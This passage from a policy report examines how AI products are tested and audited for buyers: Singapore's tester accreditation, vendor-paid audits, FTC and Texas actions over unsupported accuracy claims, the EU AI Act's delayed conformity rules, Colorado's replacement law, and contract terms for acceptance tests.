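Most participants found that ready-made test sets didn't fit their product. They usually wrote their own cases, and many added simulated users or deliberate attacks. They mostly relied on people or another language model to score the answers. The foundation concluded that people alone can't score enough answers, but that a model used as a judge must be carefully designed and compared with human judgements. It also advised testers to examine intermediate steps, such as which documents an application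 retrieved, because the final output may not show where an error began. Testers need more access to examine these steps than to check outputs alone.

The pilot mainly produced lessons about method, and its summary gives no error rates that a buyer could use to compare products. Participants also wanted standards that would make results comparable, an aim that AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* states as "same system, two testers = same outcome". Evidently they could not yet rely on two testers reaching the same result. Nobody in the pilot seems to have measured how much two testers' results would differ. A simple way to start would be to have two firms test the same application without telling either what the other found.

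A permanent programme followed in July 2025. According to *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), each test lasts up to three months and ends in a published case study or report, but the programme gives no regulatory approval. In April 2026, Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international standard for methods of testing generative AI, as w.media's *Singapore proposes new AI testing standard* (2026) reports. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't provide a common test method, but if countries adopt the proposed standard, a buyer could ask for a test that follows one.

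Deployers were also asking "who can I trust as a tester?", as Singapore's digital minister put it, according to The Edge Singapore. On 18 May 2026 she announced a scheme to accredit testing firms, which the foundation calls the first of its kind in Asia. The scheme is meant for companies that want outsiders to find weaknesses in an AI product before deployment, reports Singapore's investment agency, EDB (2026). AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that IMDA included it among three safety initiatives in October.

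AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation* explains that assessors compare the tests a firm offers with guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit. They also look at the firm's track record, finances and capacity, and expect it to commit to doing business in Singapore. The foundation charges no application or accreditation fee, so it loses no income by rejecting a firm. But an accredited firm still depends on client fees, and competence alone won't protect it from pressure to soften a report.

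### The case for and against vendor-paid audits

If the vendor pays for an audit, that one audit can serve every customer. If each school district had to test a weapons scanner itself, many would pay for the same work and small districts would probably skip it. The vendor can also give the auditor it hires access to code and records that it would not show to hundreds of buyers. Companies already pay the auditors who check their accounts, and manufacturers pay laboratories such as Underwriters Laboratories to certify consumer products.

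The main objection is that auditors who want more work have a reason to please the vendor. Lam and colleagues warn of opinion shopping, in which a company looks for the auditor most likely to approve its product. They write from experience of the New York market, where an auditor that adopts stricter independence rules than the law requires risks losing clients to one that doesn't. Accounting has much older safeguards, but Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients.

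A tester that takes no money from the vendor may still soften its criticism to protect its access to future models. Brundage and colleagues note that organisations that test advanced models often rely on the developer's goodwill for access to the next one, whoever pays them.

Other sources of money include insurers, large customers, a fund run by a regulator, and a levy on the industry. Insurers are promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well the alternatives work and don't recommend any one of them. Their level 3 does, however, require someone other than the audited company to pay. For audits that vendors fund, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, choose their own measures, and wait before taking a job with a company they have audited. They also want standard contracts that make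 it harder to shop for a favourable auditor.

When the buyer pays for testing, the vendor has no influence over the fee, but buyers also have reasons to keep quiet about bad results. British police chiefs knew of the bias in their face search software long before the data protection regulator did, although no vendor had paid for the test. After the confidential results came out, Charlotte's school district publicly defended the scanners it had bought. The people a product screens usually have no say in the contract for testing it, so they depend on whoever paid for the test to publish the results.

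## What the law requires of sellers and buyers

The United States relies mainly on punishing sellers who advertise figures without evidence. The European Union has chosen to require testing before a product goes into use, for uses it considers high-risk, but those rules don't start to apply until December 2027.

### The duty to hold evidence

US consumer protection law bans deceptive claims. The FTC treats a factual claim about a product as deceptive if the seller had no reasonable basis for it when making it. Sellers must therefore have evidence before they make a claim, a duty called substantiation. The FTC doesn't have to show that a product works badly, only that the seller lacked adequate evidence.

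The evidence a seller needs depends on the claim. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1984, a seller who advertises a particular kind of support, such as "independent tests show", must have at least that support. For other claims, the FTC considers the type of product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing and the amount of evidence experts in the field would expect. A company that settles a case usually accepts a stricter standard. Workado, for example, may now advertise a detector's accuracy only with "competent and reliable evidence".

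#### IntelliVision's "zero" bias

IntelliVision advertised its facial recognition software as among the most accurate available, with "zero gender or racial bias". According to the FTC's *Selling facial recognition technology or other biometric information technologies* (2024), the company also told customers that it had trained the software on millions of images from around the world, and that a photo or video could not fool its anti-spoofing check.

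In December 2024, the FTC alleged that IntelliVision had no evidence for its claims about accuracy and bias, so the bias case didn't depend on measuring how biased the software was. The FTC also disputed the company's claim about training. IntelliVision had used images of about 100,000 people and created variants of them with software, according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*. The article describes the training claim as "found to be false", but IntelliVision settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

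No test of ordinary size could have supported the word "zero". Suppose a vendor tests 1,000 people from each of two groups and finds an error rate of 2% in both. The 95% margin of error on the difference is about 1.2 percentage points. The vendor could truthfully advertise that any gap is probably smaller than that, but not that there is no gap.

The FTC's order against IntelliVision became final in January 2025 and runs for 20 years, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025). It bars the company from misrepresenting its facial recognition software's accuracy or how the software performs across sexes, ethnicities and skin tones. IntelliVision must support any such claim with "competent and reliable testing", but it doesn't have to test anything if it stops making these claims.

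The FTC has continued to require evidence for vendors' claims since the change of administration in January 2025. Under its new leadership, the agency brought and finalised the Workado case on similar grounds. In December 2025, however, it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, on the ground that the order burdened AI innovation. The Rytr case concerned what customers might do with the product, not a claim about how well it worked.

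#### Pieces Technologies' one in 100,000

States can enforce their own consumer protection laws. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of hospital patients' notes. At least four major Texas hospitals used the software.

Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. The two limits are equal, and a hospital could not tell from them how a critical error differs from a severe one. It would also need to know whether the company counted errors per summary or per statement, and who looked for them. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had generated more than 5.4 million inpatient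 summaries. One severe error per 100,000 summaries would amount to about 54 errors.

Texas called the figure "likely inaccurate" and alleged that Pieces "may have violated" the state's law on deceptive trade practices, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The Texas Attorney General went further when announcing the settlement, writing that the investigation had found that Pieces "made deceptive claims". Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that this misrepresented the agreement. It denied any wrongdoing and stood by its figure. No court ruled on the dispute, and a hospital can't work out the real rate from the description "likely inaccurate".

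Pieces settled with Texas through an assurance of voluntary compliance, which is a promise to the state, and paid nothing. The agreement lasts five years, though Texas may end it after one. It requires Pieces either to explain clearly what its metrics mean or to have an outside auditor substantiate them. The FTC later declined to give third-party auditors such a role in its Workado order.

The hospitals could hardly have settled the dispute themselves, since confirming the figure would have meant checking about 300,000 summaries against patients' records.

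### The EU's assessment before sale

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a vendor, which the Act calls a provider, puts a high-risk system on the market. The assessment checks the system against requirements that include accuracy, data quality and resistance to attack. Under Article 9, reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, the vendor must test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose.

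The vendor therefore can't choose a flattering metric after seeing the results, but the Act doesn't set the numbers. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the vendor makes the first judgement of what is appropriate. The vendor's instructions for use must also state the system's accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it, so a buyer has a specific claim to test.

#### Who may do the assessment

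For most high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, the vendor assesses its own system without an outside assessor, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. The exception is biometric systems, which a vendor may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards (official European technical standards) or common specifications that the Commission issues in their place. Otherwise the vendor needs a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved. If police will use the biometric system, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.

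| System | Example | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric uses in Annex III | Face search | The vendor if it has applied the standards in full, otherwise an outside assessor | 2 December 2027 |
| Other uses in Annex III | Screening job applicants or benefit claims | The vendor | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | Some medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires | 2 August 2028 |
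| Uses not listed | Contract review for a company's lawyers | Nobody | Not applicable |

The self-assessment is mostly an examination of documents. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, the vendor verifies that its quality management system complies, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that its design process and monitoring plans match that documentation. In ISO's terms, this is first-party testing. The vendor of a hiring tool could therefore complete the whole procedure without anyone outside the company testing the tool on a job application.

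The vendor also makes the first decision on whether the rules apply. A system with a listed use is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The vendor must record its reasons before sale, and authorities may ask to see them. Systems that profile people don't qualify for the exemption, which rules out most tools that score job applicants.

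#### The delay and the products it spares

The rules for Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same date. The rules were postponed mainly because the standards were late. The Commission had wanted them by August 2025, but the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline.

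Products already on sale may remain exempt for much longer. The rules will cover a system first sold before the deadline only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption applies to the type and model of the system, not just to copies already sold, so a vendor that sells its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling the same design to new customers for years without an assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

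Much will depend on what counts as a significant change. The ProtectAI guard wrongly flagged under 1% of private contracts in one version and over 60% in a later one. If regulators treated a replacement model as routine maintenance, a system that performs quite differently could keep its predecessor's exemption. But treating every update as a new design would give vendors a reason to leave known faults in place.

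#### Access to data for bias tests

One part of the 2026 amendment may help buyers sooner. A bias test usually requires data on characteristics such as ethnicity or health, which EU law strictly protects. The amendment lets deployers, as well as vendors, use such data to find and correct bias, but only where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

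It doesn't require anyone to run the test. It also forbids giving other parties access to the data, which may make it hard to hire an outside auditor. In Amsterdam, journalists wrote the code and officials ran it and returned only totals, which looks like one way to work within that limit.

### Colorado drops its impact assessments

In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law on the use of AI in important decisions. Among other things, it required impact assessments, which are written examinations of how a system may affect people. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law removes the requirement for impact assessments, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

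The text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) contains no duty to test a system, audit it or assess its impact. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in fields such as employment, housing, lending and public benefits, and covers tools that materially influence them. The main duties are to disclose information and keep records:

- The vendor must give deployers a description of the system's intended uses, the categories of training data and the system's known limitations. It must tell them about material updates within a reasonable time and keep version records for three years.
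- The deployer must tell people that it uses such a tool. If the decision goes against someone, it must explain the tool's role within 30 days and say how to request more information, including the tool's name and version number.
- The person may ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The duty to disclose "known limitations" requires a vendor to tell customers about a gap in error rates between groups only if the vendor has checked for one and found it. The law would help buyers more if it also required vendors to describe the tests they had run, so that buyers could tell when a vendor reported "no known limitations" because it hadn't tested.

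Colorado law still gives vendors and deployers some reason to test, because discrimination remains unlawful whether or not a tool influenced the decision. If a rejected applicant sues successfully, the court divides fault between the vendor and the deployer according to what each did. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new disclosure duties, and companies will usually get 60 days to correct a breach first.

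### Testing before US government use

US federal agencies have their own rules for buying and using AI. Under both the Biden and Trump administrations, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued memoranda setting minimum practices that agencies must follow before using certain AI. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces the two documents to the same decade of work by campaigners, companies and academics. The idea of testing before use remained in place when the presidency changed, though much else in AI policy did not.

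OMB's 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, directed agencies to apply certain practices to "high-impact AI", meaning AI that could have significant effects on people. One is pre-deployment testing that simulates expected real-world outcomes, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact if it affects a patient's diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment. A federal hospital that wanted to buy a sepsis alert would therefore have to consider how the alert would perform on the ward, not just its AUROC on the vendor's own data.

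This requirement is closer to what a buyer needs than the EU's, because the agency that will use the product has to make sure it is tested. But it binds only federal agencies, so a private hospital can buy the same alert without testing it. A later administration can also replace a memorandum without Congress's approval.

### What a buyer can put in the contract

Buyers can require tests as a condition of purchase even when no testing law applies to them. They have the most influence before they sign the contract. The Home Office, for instance, scored rival face-search algorithms partly on how they performed in its own tests before choosing one.

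#### A test on the buyer's own cases

The contract should specify the version, settings, cases, measure and pass mark before anyone runs the test. The pass mark has to allow for chance. If a vendor says that its product catches 80% of wrong benefit claims, and the council tests it on 50 wrong claims, a product exactly as good as the vendor says would often miss a pass mark of 40.

| True share of wrong claims caught | Chance of passing at 40 of 50 | Chance of passing at 35 of 50 |
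|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58% | 97% |
| 70% | 8% | 57% |
| 60% | 0.2% | 10% |

With a pass mark of 35, an honest vendor is fairly safe from failing, but the council is more likely than not to accept a product that catches only 70%. Testing more cases reduces both risks. With 200 wrong claims and a pass mark of 150, a product that catches 80% would pass about 97% of the time, and one that catches 70% would pass only about 7% of the time. The contract also needs a limit on false positives, or a product could pass by flagging everyone.

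#### Notice of new versions

The buyer needs to know which version it is running and when that will change. Colorado's law will require notice of material updates "within a reasonable time", which could mean after the update has gone live. A contract can require advance notice, continued access to the old version for a period, and a chance to rerun the acceptance test before the update takes effect. Security fixes may need an exception, since a delay would leave a known weakness open.

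A buyer in the EU should also check whether it is taking on the vendor's legal duties. An employer that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for screening applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system. The original vendor must then supply documentation, information about known failures and access for testing, unless it has clearly prohibited customers from turning its system into a high-risk one. The employer should look for such a prohibition before building the tool, because it could become responsible for the assessment without the vendor's help.

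#### A right to publish

Some software licences forbid customers to publish test results. A buyer can ask to remove that term, or at least for permission to share results with regulators, other buyers and the people the product is used to assess. Vendors reasonably worry that security findings would help attackers, so the contract can allow the buyer to publish overall rates immediately but keep the details of a successful attack private until the vendor has had time to fix the weakness. If Charlotte's school district had seen another buyer's test results for knives, it would have known about Evolv's weak performance regardless of what the company disclosed.

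#### A way out

A right to cancel matters most in a long contract. The FTC's proposed order against Evolv offered cancellation only to certain schools that signed contracts within a 15-month period. A buyer can write into its own contract a right to cancel and recover part of the fee if the product fails a repeat test. This works only if the buyer can still do the job another way, so it shouldn't dismantle the old process in the first month.

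The buyer can't use the contract to pass all the legal risk to the vendor. In Colorado, a clause is void if it makes one party cover liability for the other's part in unlawful discrimination. So an employer that sets a discriminatory cut-off itself can't rely on the vendor's promise to pay.

A small employer that buys a subscription online will rarely get any of these terms. It could instead buy through a larger group, or choose a vendor with a free trial and use the trial to test the application on its own cases.

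### Should the law require an audit?

The usual objections to compulsory audits are cost and immature standards, and recent events in Europe give these some support. The European Union justified its delay partly by saying that the compliance burden was "heavier than expected" and that standards and national authorities were not ready. A vendor that pays for an assessment before the standards exist may have to pay again when they arrive. Small vendors might drop out as a result, leaving buyers with fewer products to choose from. A badly designed audit can also do harm by making a weak result look authoritative, as when a company presents a New York bias audit, which has no pass mark, as proof of fairness.

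Supporters reply that most buyers can't check products themselves. A hospital can't review 300,000 summaries, and an employer with 200 applicants a year can't detect a gap of one or two points between groups. The people a product rejects are even less able to check, since they never see the contract. Contract terms protect the parties that negotiate them, and a deployer content with a biased tool has no reason to ask for a bias test.

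Punishing false claims doesn't fill this gap, because a cautious company can avoid punishment by publishing no figures. Punishment also comes late. Workado had been advertising its 98.3% figure for well over a year before the FTC announced its case, and customers who had relied on it got no money back under the order.

The lack of agreed standards is a stronger objection to a compulsory pass mark than to a duty to run a test and publish the version tested, the cases, the threshold and the error rates. Nobody has agreed, for example, what false positive rate a welfare model may have. But independent researchers have run such tests and published these details for sepsis alerts and legal research tools without an official standard. The duty would still cost money, and it would make most sense where a wrong answer can make someone lose a job, a benefit or their liberty.

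The European Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring, welfare and the other uses that vendors now assess themselves. It must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough qualified assessors. To judge how well self-assessment works, it would need someone to retest a sample of the products that vendors had passed.
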